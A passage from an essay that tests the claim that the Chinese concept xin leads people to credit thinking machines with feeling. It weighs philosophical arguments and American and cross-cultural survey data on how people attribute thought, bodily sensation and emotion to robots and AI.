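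The argument about bats doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Nagel assumed that bats have experience and argued that we cannot know what it is like. Applied to machines, this supports uncertainty rather than denial. According to a note in their own article, a team of neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers judged that current AI systems are not conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems that meet the team's indicators of consciousness. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the gap is unbridgeable.

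The moon illustrates xin better than Zhang and Yu's use of it suggests, because recognising the moon and missing home happen together. But machines can take in culture too, as the second half of their article shows. They describe a computer-vision project that had far more images of Americans than of Indians or Chinese, and that labelled a white woman in a wedding dress "bride" but an Indian bride "costume" and "performance". A machine could presumably learn in the same way that the moon goes with homesickness. Zhang and Yu would no doubt answer that learning the association is not the same as being homesick, but that would mean machines lack feeling, not culture.

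In their conclusion, they use "heart" in yet another sense. They want Chinese AI products to have a "Chinese heart" (中国心), meaning high-quality Chinese training texts, ethical guidance, practical usefulness and suitable regulation. This heart consists of values and loyalties, and engineers could install it in a machine that feels nothing. Anyone who counts how often Chinese writers give AI a "heart" will therefore overestimate how much feeling they attribute to it.

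Shen Shunfu of Shandong University ties xin most closely to a living body, though he writes about classical texts, not machines. In *心脏与心灵* (2026) ("The heart and the mind"), he argues that xin in classical Chinese means the physical heart and that translating it as "mind" is a mistake. Among other evidence, he cites the classical philosopher Xunzi, who uses xin both for the heart cut from the chest of the minister Bi Gan and for the organ that governs the senses. In Shen's view, the same heart keeps a person alive, desires things and thinks. It consists of qi, so its thinking is always partly bodily, and Shen calls this kind of thinking "warm" cognition.

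Shen contrasts it with the mind described by the seventeenth-century French philosopher René Descartes, which has no size, shape or bodily features. Shen thinks Descartes needed such a mind to explain scientific reasoning. A living person who adds 5 and 7 may make a mistake and get 13, but in science the answer has to be 12. If some reasoning cannot go wrong, Descartes could infer that a pure reasoner does it. Shen finds no such pure reasoner in traditional Chinese philosophy.

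On this account a computer has no xin, because it has no living heart. But computers are good at adding 5 and 7 without error, and Shen's division places the thinking that people find most impressive in a machine with Descartes' pure reasoner rather than with the heart. A reader of Shen can therefore admire that thinking without believing that the machine feels anything. The cultural argument depends on people treating a machine's reasoning as a sign of xin, and Shen's division gives them a reason not to treat it that way.

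The requirement of a heart is hard to defend today, when we know that the brain does the thinking. If defenders of xin can move it from the heart to the brain, they have to explain why it could not also exist in a machine. Shen himself quotes Wang Yangming, a Confucian of the Ming dynasty, who said that xin is not a lump of flesh, since the dead still have the lump but cannot see or hear, and that wherever there is awareness there is xin. Read on its own, this suggests that a machine with awareness would have a xin whatever it was made of. Shen thinks that people who read it this way take it out of context. He believes Wang meant that we should understand the bodily heart through what it does, not that xin could exist without a body.

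Wang Qian, in *“心”“脑”之辨的当代认知价值* ("The contemporary cognitive value of distinguishing 'heart' and 'brain'"), worries that people who now confuse the two words are losing the ability to think with the heart. He considers this an irreplaceable form of human intelligence and thinks the spread of AI makes its value clearer. In his account, machines lack the unity of thinking and feeling, which is the opposite of the conclusion the cultural argument predicts.

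### Buddhists and Confucians who disagree about machines

Buddhist writers have also reached opposite conclusions about machines, although they don't start from xin as Mencius understood it. Han Xiao (2020), in *機器之心* ("The heart of the machine"), asks whether AI counts as a sentient being in Theravada, the Buddhism of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia. In this tradition, feeling is one of the five "aggregates" that make up a person, along with body, perception, mental formations and consciousness. Han argues that AI's cognition contains no pleasure or pain, does not form a continuous consciousness and produces no karma, and that AI lacks compassion. Han concludes that AI is, for now, only a mechanical simulation of intelligence.

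The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, a practising Buddhist, reached the opposite conclusion. Kimura (2015), in *Hybridity of robotics and Buddhism*, quotes his statement that "a robot is already enlightened" and admits to being puzzled by it. Moro Shigeki (2020), in *AI·佛性·倫理* ("AI, Buddha-nature, ethics"), explains that Mori believed robots have Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening, but criticises him for denying an ethical character to anything that isn't human. Buddha-nature is also different from the ability to feel pain. Moro also rejects as an invented tradition the popular story that the Japanese have always seen plants as future Buddhas and are therefore open to spirits in technology. This is a reason not to treat an old doctrine as evidence of what a whole people believes.

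Confucians disagree among themselves too. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that the gentleman, his ideal of a virtuous person, is not a vessel, meaning a tool with a limited use. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, explains that many Confucian scholars therefore consider "Confucian AI" a contradiction, since virtue isn't a programmed rule. Sor-hoon Tan makes the related objection that AI lacks the human relationships through which Confucians develop virtue. Bin Song thinks that Chinese philosophy can accommodate AI better than Western traditions do, because its view of the world includes humanity, the physical environment and machines together, though a person can accept machines as part of the world without believing that they feel anything.

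Seok himself doesn't think Confucian AI is a contradiction. He suggests training AI systems for particular roles, such as friend, adviser or companion, so that they learn the duties of each role instead of applying the same general rules to everyone. At the end, he leaves open whether the Confucian heart-mind is computational and whether a machine could learn its "affective disposition and inner dedication".

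The answers would determine which way the conditional applies. If the heart-mind is a kind of computation, a machine could in principle have all of it, including the feeling; otherwise, even a very capable machine might have none. Seok's practical proposal can go ahead either way, since a machine could carry out the duties of a friend without any inner dedication. For the same reason, good conduct in a role is poor evidence of a heart-mind.

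### Whether a machine could be angry without feeling

Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, defends the possibility of machine emotion by arguing that some emotions don't require feeling. His target is what he calls the "naïve argument" that machines cannot have emotions because having emotions requires the capacity to feel, and machines cannot feel. A "mature" version adds that feeling requires consciousness, which machines lack. Vaidya disputes the link between emotion and feeling but does not challenge the claim that machines cannot feel.

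Vaidya's main example is anger. A man who has been wronged can use meditation or breathing exercises to slow his heart and calm the feeling of anger, perhaps until he feels almost nothing. He still judges that the other person harmed him, and he may act on that judgement later. Vaidya says this man is still angry. If so, the judgement, rather than the feeling or the bodily tension, is essential to anger.

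Critics might say that the man now has a different kind of anger, with a separate kind for each level of feeling. Vaidya replies that this would create far too many kinds, since every small drop in heart rate would produce a new one. Critics might also find it absurd to call someone angry who feels nothing, but Vaidya accepts that consequence. A harder case is a woman who is afraid of falling from a bridge she knows is safe. Most people would surely say she is afraid, but on Vaidya's view she has only a feeling like fear and not the emotion itself, because she judges that there is nothing to fear.

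Vaidya's example also falls short of refuting the naïve argument, which requires only a *capacity* to feel. The man who has calmed himself still has that capacity, and he probably felt his anger before he learned to control it. His case shows at most that a being who can feel may be angry while feeling nothing. Vaidya could reply by distinguishing what anger is from how it usually comes about, as he does when he discusses its bodily causes. But then he needs a separate reason to think that something that has never felt anything could be angry.

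The rest of his case concerns judgement. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for someone, from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, speech and action. A self-driving car can register a person on a crossing as a probability and brake, although Vaidya thinks it has no phenomenal consciousness. He expects machines to achieve general intelligence, and with it access consciousness and the ability to make the judgements that constitute anger. But the argument he cites to connect the two concludes only that access consciousness requires general intelligence, and he needs general intelligence to be sufficient for access consciousness.

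This reasoning would mostly not help someone who starts from xin. Vaidya's argument about anger assumes that a judgement can survive when the feeling has gone, which people who hold the concept of xin deny. Slote, who finds some emotion in every belief, would say that the calm man still has a feeling too mild to notice. To use Vaidya's argument, people who hold the concept would have to give up the part that makes them different from Western respondents.

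Vaidya's exceptions are also awkward for them. He thinks sympathy, empathy and compassion are essentially feelings, so a machine that cannot feel cannot have them. Compassion includes the pity in Mencius's story of the child at the well. Vaidya's machine might judge that someone ought to save the child, but it could not pity them. Mencius says anyone without that pity is not human.

People who start from xin could still use one part of Vaidya's argument. If he is right that a machine could judge that someone had wronged it, they could add their own belief that no such judgement is free of feeling, and conclude that the machine feels. Hansen's reading of early Chinese thought gives some support to this, because on that reading, to judge something *shi* or *fei* is already to favour or reject it. But Zhang Jing could reply that a machine without a subject only produces words that look like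 a judgement. Vaidya also says that anyone who takes all emotions to be feelings can reject his conclusion, and people who start from xin have more reason than most to do that.

### Whether the origin of a concept discredits a judgement

The cultural argument has a normative version, about what people ought to believe. Suppose Americans believe that machines don't feel because they inherited a Western habit of separating thought from feeling, and might have judged otherwise with a different upbringing. Should that make them less confident in their belief?

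Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Someone identifies the cause of a belief and argues that it has no connection with whether the belief is true. Descartes and his successors divided up the mind without any knowledge of chatbots. If their division leads people today to deny that machines feel, it would do so whether or not the machines felt anything. Machines might still lack feeling, but these people would have no good reason to believe it.

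A belief doesn't become unreliable just because its origin depends on chance. Most people believe that the earth goes round the sun because they grew up after Copernicus, and they would have believed the opposite if they had grown up in the Middle Ages. We still keep the belief, because astronomers have evidence that doesn't depend on when anyone grew up. Showing that a belief arose by chance weakens it most when such evidence is missing. There is no agreed test for feeling in machines, so the origin of people's judgements matters more here than in astronomy.

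The obvious reply is that the debunking argument discredits attributions based on xin just as much, since that concept also predates chatbots. A Chinese respondent who credits a machine with feeling only because an inherited concept joins feeling to thinking would do so whether or not the machine felt anything. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore distrust both judgements, rather than reject the Western one and adopt the Chinese one as unbiased.

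I think this reply succeeds against anyone who relies on inheritance alone, but believing that thought and feeling always come together is a stronger claim than being able to conceive of thought without feeling. The belief rules out thought without feeling in advance, while someone who can conceive of it can still decide that a particular machine has both. The separation of thought and feeling becomes an equally strong claim only when people treat it as a reason to deny that machines feel.

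Shen's history can support either side of the dispute about debunking. If Descartes' concept of a pure mind arose to explain why 5 and 7 must make 12, it would be unfair to call it a mere accident of Western culture. But a concept meant to explain certainty in reasoning may be a poor guide to which things feel. The concept of xin rested partly on good observation, since people die when their hearts stop, and partly on a mistake about which organ thinks. Shen also notes that some ancient Greeks, including Empedocles, put thinking in the heart. So "the Western concept" has changed a good deal, and a debunker has to say which version living Americans inherited.

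Vaidya distinguishes the conditions under which we are willing to ascribe an emotion to something from the conditions it must satisfy to have one. Surveys measure the first, and the debunking argument is about whether our willingness to ascribe feeling is a reliable guide to the second. If willingness determined whether a machine feels, the same chatbot could feel in one country and not in another, which is hard to believe. To find out who is right, people would need reasons that concern the machine itself, such as Slote's argument that belief contains emotion or Xu's argument about bodily feeling. Someone raised with either concept can examine whether those arguments are good.

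The debunking argument also requires that people with the concept of xin would judge differently. Zhang Jing starts from Confucian and Buddhist theories of mind and still denies that machines have a xin. Han argues on Buddhist grounds that machines have no pleasure or pain. Zhang and Yu are weaker evidence because they rely heavily on Nagel and other Western philosophers. A few scholars cannot show what most people in China would say, but they show that a person can deny that machines feel without first separating feeling from thought. If many Chinese respondents reason the same way, Americans could stop separating the two and still have no reason to change their judgement about machines.

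## Why American respondents deny machines feeling

According to the cultural argument, Americans can credit a machine with thought but deny it feeling because they inherited a habit of separating the two. This is right only if ordinary Americans separate thinking from feeling when they judge minds, and if that separation is what keeps their ratings of machine feeling so low. There is fairly good evidence that they make a separation, although not quite the one between thinking and feeling that the argument assumes. It seems doubtful that the separation explains the low ratings, because Americans credit a beetle with about as much sensation as cognition.

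### Why the 2007 survey cannot answer the question

Gray and colleagues (2007) found two dimensions, agency and experience, by grouping capacities on which 13 characters ranked in a similar order, so the dimensions are not direct evidence of the habit. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) point out in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that characters can rank similarly on two capacities without anyone thinking the capacities are related. Heavier mammals, for example, tend to have longer pregnancies. If one group of zoo visitors ranked the animals by weight and another by length of pregnancy, the two rankings would be similar even if no visitor saw any connection.

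The cultural argument is about how a person moves from judging that a machine thinks to judging that it feels. Observing this requires both ratings from the same person. It also helps if people disagree about the robot, because a researcher can then check whether those who rate its thinking highly also rate its feeling highly. The 2007 analysis used only the robot's average standing on each capacity, and averaging removed any such disagreement.

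Weisman and colleagues reversed the design by asking each American participant about many capacities of the same being. In their first study, 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot on 40 capacities, from getting hungry to doing computations. The researchers chose beetles and robots because they expected people to disagree about both. They repeated the study with another 406 people, had 200 people rate the beetle and the robot side by side, and had 431 people each rate one of 21 entities, from an adult human to a stapler.

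All four studies produced three factors instead of two. Weisman and colleagues called them body, heart and mind:

- Body covers bodily sensation and need, including hunger, pain, tiredness, fear and pleasure.
- Heart covers social emotions such as embarrassment, pride, love and guilt, along with telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint.
- Mind covers perception and cognition, including remembering things, recognising someone, seeing, sensing temperatures and working towards a goal.

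When the researchers compared characters using their own 40 capacities, they found agency and experience again. So the 2007 result is sound, but it describes how people tell different beings apart, not which capacities people think belong together.

The results for thought fit the cultural argument poorly. In the first study, "having thoughts" loaded .55 on heart and .51 on body but only .21 on mind, so people who credited a being with thoughts tended to credit it with pride and pain too. "Reasoning about things" was split between mind (.56) and heart (.49). "Holding beliefs" went with pride and guilt, at .77 on heart. This fits Slote's view, although Weisman and colleagues suspect that participants took "beliefs" to mean moral convictions. The capacities that stood clearly apart from feeling were ones such as remembering, recognising and seeing, which a camera with a hard drive can more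 or less do. These Americans separated feeling much more sharply from information processing than from thought.

Even this method doesn't fully remove the effect of differences between characters. Doing computations loaded −.73 on the body factor, probably because the analysis combined ratings of robots, which compute but don't eat, with ratings of beetles, which do the reverse. With 21 entities, the loading shrank to −.40 and the three factors remained, so they don't seem to depend on the contrast between robots and beetles.

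### The dispute over the number of dimensions

Other researchers have counted the dimensions differently. In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) objects that many capacities in the 2007 data loaded almost equally on both dimensions, and that the agency dimension combined things as different as planning, memory and morality. He ran new studies with longer lists of capacities. In the first, he analysed data from 148 students at an American university, who each rated one of 16 agents on 28 capacities.

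Malle relied mainly on parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. In this method, a computer scrambles the ratings many times to break any real connection between the capacities, and records how large a factor chance alone can produce. The researcher then keeps only the factors from the original ratings that are larger than those produced by chance. Malle kept three factors. Affect grouped hunger and pain with anger and joy. Moral and mental regulation grouped values and shame with deliberating and planning. Reality interaction grouped perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. The same three factors appeared when 415 people rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot on 54 capacities.

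In Malle's student data, affect correlated only .18 with reality interaction and .21 with regulation, whereas regulation and reality interaction correlated .42 with each other. This fits the claim that Americans see only a weak link between thinking and feeling, although the mix of agents, which included animals, a large company and an advanced robot, may have lowered the correlations.

The number of factors changed when Malle, in his last study, asked some participants which capacities they would like a robot to have. Five factors fit their answers best, because positive emotions separated from negative ones and morality separated from understanding other people. For example, an owner might well want a home robot to show gratitude but never get angry.

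At the other extreme, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, argue that people perceive minds along a single dimension, from no mind to a highly developed one. They asked psychology students in Sydney, between 37 and 156 in each data set, to rate at least 40 entities, including Siri, a chair, a whale and the United Nations. One dimension explained 80% to 85% of the variance. They also applied nine statistical methods to 500 resampled versions of each data set, and nearly all indicated one dimension.

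The cultural argument assumes that people separate thinking from feeling, which they would not do if they judged minds on a single scale. But Tzelios and colleagues averaged the ratings over participants before counting dimensions, so they too were comparing entities. They also used only six to nine capacities in each study, which makes it hard for a second or third dimension to appear, and they acknowledge that a longer list might change the result. Even when one dimension explains 80% of the variance, a few entities can still fall far from the line, as Kismet did in 2007.

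The number of factors may also vary with culture. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found the two familiar factors, agency and experience, among American adults and Canadian students. They found three among Indigenous Fijians and Fijians of Indian descent, and the additional factor included items about social relationships. The factors also depend on whose minds are being judged. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* (2025), American adults who judged infants and children of different ages distinguished bodily sensation from cognition and control, and also separated social connection from negative affect.

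Nearly every factor solution with more than one factor separates hunger and pain from remembering, so that much of the first premise holds. The solutions differ mainly in where they place the emotions. Weisman and colleagues found pride and guilt in a separate group, while Malle's students grouped shame with deliberation and joy with hunger. Neither result suggests a culture that separates all emotion from all thinking.

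### The missing body

A rival explanation, which doesn't rely on the history of Western philosophy, is that people deny that machines feel because the feelings covered in surveys belong to living bodies. Hunger leads an animal to eat, and pain alerts it to injury. A robot doesn't eat and has no flesh to injure, so a respondent can deny that it feels either without having any opinion about reason and emotion.

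Part of the low score may come from the questions. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, observe that the 2007 questionnaire asks about plainly biological capacities such as hunger, which people cannot attribute to non-living things even when they see some kind of mind in them. Instead of asking people to rate capacities, they had them place each thing between pairs of opposite words. They again found two dimensions, this time emotion and intelligence, so the division evidently doesn't depend entirely on questions about hunger.

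One way to compare the two explanations is to look at how Americans judge the beetle. A general habit of separating thought from feeling would not be specific to robots, so one might expect to see it in judgements of insects too. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2021), in *Emotions as the product of body and mind*, reanalysed ratings by 1,758 American adults from studies run between December 2015 and September 2018. They scored each assessment from 0 to 1 for body, heart and mind by averaging the ratings of six capacities for each. "Body" means how much bodily sensation a participant credited to the being, not whether it has a physical body.

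The table shows average gaps between these scores, calculated from coefficients published by Weisman and colleagues. The first group took part in the original beetle-and-robot study. The other two groups answered simpler questions written for children.

| Participants | Being | Mind minus body | Mind minus heart | Body minus heart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 405 adults | Robot | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
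| 405 adults | Beetle | −0.03 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 200 adults | Robot | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| 200 adults | Beetle | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 200 children aged 7 to 9 | Robot | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 200 children aged 7 to 9 | Beetle | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For the robot, the adults' mind scores are far above both their body and their heart scores, which is the thinking–feeling gap again. For the beetle, the mind and body scores are almost equal. Americans who supposedly keep thought and feeling apart credited an insect with as much sensation as cognition. (They gave it much less pride and guilt, which is understandable.)

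A defender of the cultural argument could reply that separating heart from mind only allows people to credit a robot with thought but not feeling, and that they do so for a further reason, such as the robot's not being alive. This is reasonable, but it means that the robot's lack of a living body explains most of the judgement. People in China also know that robots aren't alive, so they have the same reason to deny them feeling unless xin somehow overrides it.

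The bodily explanation has weaknesses of its own. A physical body is not enough, since the Roomba came last for experience in Ladak and colleagues' ratings of AI systems, while the robot puppy came first. People would have to be looking for a living body, or at least one that resembles an animal's. Malle also questions the label "body", because almost half of the capacities that load highly on that factor are basic emotions such as fear, anger and calm. If the factor is about basic feeling, "Americans deny robots bodily sensation" only repeats the finding it should explain. A beetle also differs from a robot in many ways besides being alive, so a proper test would vary how lifelike a machine's body is while keeping its abilities the same.

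### What happens to feeling as a machine's mind improves

Weisman and colleagues also asked how people's ratings of social emotion depend on their other two ratings. They combined the data from all the adults and fitted this equation:

heart = 0.01 + 0.20 × body − 0.04 × mind + 0.34 × (body × mind)

The last term is an interaction, which adds to the heart score only when body and mind are both above zero. In the next table, the adult column shows the results of putting extreme values into this equation, and the other column shows the results from the equation for 445 children aged four to nine.

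| Body | Mind | Predicted heart, adults | Predicted heart, children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

An adult who credits a being with full mind but no bodily sensation is therefore likely to credit it with no social emotion (the prediction is −0.03, effectively zero). If the adult also credits it with full bodily sensation, the prediction rises to 0.51.

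The earlier equation for the cultural argument, E = a + bA, used one fixed coupling b for each group. For American adults and social emotion, the coupling instead depends on how much bodily sensation they see in the being. It is −0.04 + 0.34 × body, or 0.30 for a being with full bodily sensation and about zero for one with none. So if Americans rate a machine's bodily sensation at zero and its mind score doubles from 0.5 to 1, its heart score should stay where it was. Greater capability alone would therefore widen the gap between the thinking and the feeling they attribute to it.

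That prediction assumes that the body score stays the same, and the equation doesn't explain what makes people attribute bodily sensation to a being. If a very capable machine led someone to raise its body score from 0 to 0.3, the predicted heart score for a full mind would rise from −0.03 to 0.13. The equation also comes from comparisons between people and between beings, and nobody in these studies watched a machine improve.

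The pattern also may not show that people think emotion depends on sensation and cognition. In 96% to 99% of adult assessments, mind scored at least as high as heart, and in 89% to 96%, body did. Weisman and colleagues take this as evidence that people regard sensation and cognition as more basic. But people may simply consider it a bigger claim to say that something feels guilt than that it feels hunger or can see, without thinking that guilt depends on either. The interaction is harder to explain this way, though it could partly reflect the many ratings bunched at the bottom of the scale.

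If Weisman and colleagues are right, American adults view emotion in a way that is closer to xin than the cultural argument implies. They treat pride and love as joint products of sensing and thinking, much as some scientific theories do. They readily accept that something can think without feeling emotion, but almost never that it can feel emotion without thinking.

The cultural argument could still hold if the coefficient for mind alone differs between cultures. This coefficient measures how much the social emotion people attribute to a being with no bodily sensation changes as its mind score rises. For American adults it is −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.00). If people who hold the concept of xin infer "it feels" directly from "it thinks", their coefficient should be clearly positive. With a coefficient of 0.3, for instance, a machine with full mind and no bodily sensation would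 score about 0.3 on heart instead of zero.

Among American children, the coefficient for mind alone is positive, at 0.21, and there is no sign of the interaction. The seven- to nine-year-olds even attributed more social emotion than bodily sensation to the robot (−0.16 in the earlier table). The evidence isn't strong, since the interval for the coefficient runs from 0.03 to 0.40 and children's answers varied a good deal. But it suggests that the adult pattern takes years to learn, and Weisman and colleagues expect what people learn about emotion to vary between cultures.

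It could vary in the opposite direction from what the cultural argument predicts. Someone who thinks of xin as Shen does, as the living heart in the chest, might insist on bodily sensation even more firmly than an American. They would give mind alone a coefficient of zero, and might also credit the machine with less mind.

### Telling people that an AI feels

The same one-way pattern appears when researchers tell people what an AI's capacities are instead of letting them guess. Pauketat and colleagues described both the autonomy and the sentience of the imaginary assistant Corion in their third experiment, with 741 American participants, and their fourth, with 1,451. One group read that Corion was both autonomous and sentient, another that it was only autonomous, a third that it was only sentient, and a fourth that it was neither.

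Pauketat and colleagues report each effect as a partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a rating that a description accounts for once the effects of the other description are set aside. The sentience description accounted for .05 of the variation in perceived autonomy in the third experiment and .04 in the fourth. The autonomy description accounted for .02 of the variation in perceived sentience in both. Respondents therefore inferred autonomy from sentience more strongly than the reverse, but neither effect was large. By comparison, each description accounted for between .62 and .74 of the variation in ratings of the capacity it described.

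Participants mostly believed what they read. When the text said that Corion had no feelings, adding that it chose its own goals made little difference. This supports the modest part of the first premise, that Americans can easily imagine a self-directed agent that feels nothing.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the idea of sentience includes much of the idea of autonomy. In a pilot study, 100 Americans ranked the capacities they associated with each word. For autonomy they chose a small set that included free will, self-control and making one's own choices. For sentience they chose pain, pleasure and moods, but also self-awareness, free will and human-like intelligence. Someone who hears that an AI is sentient may therefore assume that it has a will of its own, but hearing that it is autonomous does not similarly suggest that it has feelings. The words cannot be the whole cause, because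 the difference remained in the fourth experiment, which used neither label.

Experience with machines may also contribute. Pauketat and colleagues note that people can easily picture a machine that acts by itself without feeling, such as a Roomba, but struggle to picture one that feels but has no autonomy. The descriptions may also have been unevenly matched. The sentient Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities" as well as moods, so readers could have thought it was a more powerful machine. In every version, Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, which could encourage sympathy for any assistant.

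These experiments seem to conflict with the regression. In the first experiment, autonomy alone raised Corion's sentience rating by about 30 points out of 100, yet the regression implies that a better mind adds nothing. Part of the conflict arises because the sentience scale includes perceiving with the senses, which Weisman and colleagues count as mind.

The rest may come from how people think of autonomy. In the 2017 studies, "having free will" loaded .71 on body, alongside hunger and pain. This surprised Weisman and colleagues, who suspect that people understood free will as the ability to start acting without an outside cause, as animals do. If so, Americans might credit more feeling to an assistant that switches itself on and picks its own goals, because they associate such initiative with bodily sensation, but no more to one that only solves harder problems. No experiment described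 here has separated independence from intelligence, but testing a version of Corion with greater intelligence and no independence would do so.

### Whether American judgements are changing

The ratings used in the regression date from 2015 to 2018, before most Americans had talked with a chatbot. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a May 2024 survey of a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. Respondents estimated how likely it was that any AI system had subjective experience, defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16% because a minority gave much higher figures.

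The same public expected this to change, with the median probability rising to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. These forecasts count against a strict version of the bodily explanation, since people who thought that only living bodies could feel should have given low figures for every year. But some respondents may have imagined future machines with something like living bodies, and the definition included perceiving, which Americans attribute to machines more easily than pain.

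A majority also thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. So for these tasks, many Americans already connect capability with feeling, although according to the cultural argument only people who hold the concept of xin do so. This connection could lead them to infer feeling from an AI's good book, but anyone already sure that the AI feels nothing might instead decide that the book isn't much good. The survey also covered 582 AI researchers, and no majority of them thought that any of the capabilities required subjective experience.

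A survey from a single month cannot show whether attributions of feeling have risen since 2023. Its results can't be compared directly with the older ratings either, because respondents then rated the capacities of "a robot", while respondents to this survey gave a probability about AI systems in general. Pauketat and colleagues ran their third experiment after the release of ChatGPT and apparently ran the first two before it, but the third also had a different design. They cite a repeated national survey in which more Americans expected harm from AI in 2023 than in 2021. Opinion about AI can therefore change within two years, but people can become more afraid of a machine without believing that it feels.

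Even a clear rise in how much feeling Americans attribute to machines could have several causes. Newer systems are more capable, act more independently and talk more fluently about emotions, and people may respond to any of these changes. To tell whether Americans had begun to infer feeling from thinking, researchers would have to ask the same people to rate the mind, body and heart of several systems each year, and check whether the coefficient for mind alone had moved away from zero.

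## Whether lay concepts in China and Japan join thinking and feeling

The cultural argument is about people who answer surveys today, but Hansen found the idea of a single thinking and feeling faculty in ancient texts. The argument works only if ordinary people in China still hold that idea as a lay concept, which would show in their everyday judgements even if they couldn't put it into words.

In the surveys that come closest to testing this, people in China and Japan have a divided concept of mind, separating memory from hunger and pain much as Americans do. They may still connect emotion with thinking more closely than Americans do, but the evidence for this is limited.

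### The same simple questions in five countries

The main evidence comes from a team of psychologists and anthropologists led by Kara Weisman, who had earlier found that Americans' judgements fell into three groups, body, heart and mind. The team questioned 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu.

Sloat's article *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions*, which draws on an interview with Weisman, reports that the team chose the five places for their range of religious traditions and local ideas about the mind. Researchers approached adults in public places, such as a bus station, and asked for five minutes of their time. They found most of the children through elementary schools.

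The researchers deliberately asked simple questions, such as whether a beetle can feel love or a ghost gets hungry. The beings and things in the study included a rock, a cell phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost, according to a news release from UMass Amherst, where one of the anthropologists works. Weisman told Sloat that such questions let her study what ordinary people think about the mind and the body without asking them anything intimidating. They also make people less likely to recite a doctrine. Someone who has read Mencius at school might say that the xin both thinks and feels if a researcher asked directly, but probably wouldn't think of Mencius when asked about a beetle.

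The researchers then used factor analysis to see which answers went together. They grouped each population's answers separately instead of sorting them into the three groups found in the American answers, and used the American adults only as a comparison when interpreting the results. The analysis could therefore detect an undivided concept of thinking and feeling if a population had one.

In all five countries, among both adults and children, cognitive abilities such as memory and thought formed one group, and bodily sensations such as hunger and pain formed another. Weisman gives the example of a chicken, which some people say feels hunger and pain but has no memory. In other cases, people attribute cognitive abilities without bodily sensations.

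Malle (2021), in *What the mind is*, a commentary on the study, concludes that people in diverse cultures share a conception of mind with a few dimensions: bodily sensation, cognition and, in some places, emotion. The result also fits a claim by Slingerland (2018), in *Mind and Body in Early China*, that people everywhere are "weak" dualists, who see some difference in kind between mind and body. But data from five countries can't establish what people everywhere believe, and separating memory from hunger falls short of dualism. Weisman described the intuition to Sloat as one in which minds or souls are not entirely part of the physical world. The answers about chickens don't show that much, because people can distinguish memory from hunger without having a view about whether either is physical.

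The common result rules out one version of the cultural argument's third premise. If xin meant a single "think-feeling" to Chinese adults today, so that memory and hunger belonged together, their answers should have formed one group. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that xin was never mainly about hunger. The emotions in Mencius are pity and shame, so the argument depends most on where Chinese adults place emotions of that kind.

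### Where Chinese adults put emotions

The countries differed most over emotions and social abilities. Sloat reports that adults in the United States, Thailand and China treated these as a third group, separate from sensation and cognition. Adults in Ghana and Vanuatu had no clear equivalent. Those in Ghana grouped feeling love and feeling proud more closely with the cognitive abilities, while those in Vanuatu grouped feeling proud with bodily sensation and feeling happy with cognition.

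Chinese adults resembled Americans, and Ghanaians came closest to joining emotion to cognition. This fits poorly with the cultural argument, which would lead one to expect Chinese adults to join the two and Americans to keep them apart. If these groupings determined what people say about machines, Ghanaians would be the most likely to move from "it remembers" to "it feels proud". The UMass Amherst release connects Ghanaian ideas about the mind with a need to protect one's private inner life from malevolent people, which is unrelated to the idea of a heart that thinks. So people can evidently place emotions near the mind without the concept of xin, and speaking a language that uses the word widely doesn't guarantee that they will.

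The available accounts give little detail about the Chinese result. Sloat gives examples of where particular emotions fell in Ghana and Vanuatu but none for China. The UMass Amherst release lists the possible places for emotions (with the body, with the mind or in a category of their own) but doesn't identify which applied to China. Neither account gives loadings or correlations for Chinese adults. The claim that they resembled Americans therefore depends on a journalist's summary, and two populations can both have a third group without putting the same capacities in it. For example, guilt might sit firmly among the emotions in one country and halfway between emotion and cognition in the other. The Chinese sample was also only about 140 passers-by who agreed to stop, so it cannot represent the whole country.

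The survey's questions may also have missed something. In the UMass Amherst release, the team suggests that most people in history have viewed mental life in terms of good and bad, rather than through neutral categories like "cognition" and "emotion". If Chinese speakers chiefly associate xin with conscience, a survey about hunger, memory and love might not show it.

The children's answers suggest that culture may have the most influence on how people understand emotions. In each country, children were most like the local adults in how they separated mind from body, and least like them in how they understood emotions. People seem to distinguish mind from body early and to learn the place of emotions over many years. Chinese children presumably learn about emotions in a language that constantly mentions the heart, but if Sloat's summary is right, they still grow up to group emotion and cognition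 separately.

### Separate groups that still rise together

None of this establishes how strongly Chinese adults connect thinking and feeling, because factor analysis can separate the two even when people who rate one highly nearly always rate the other highly too.

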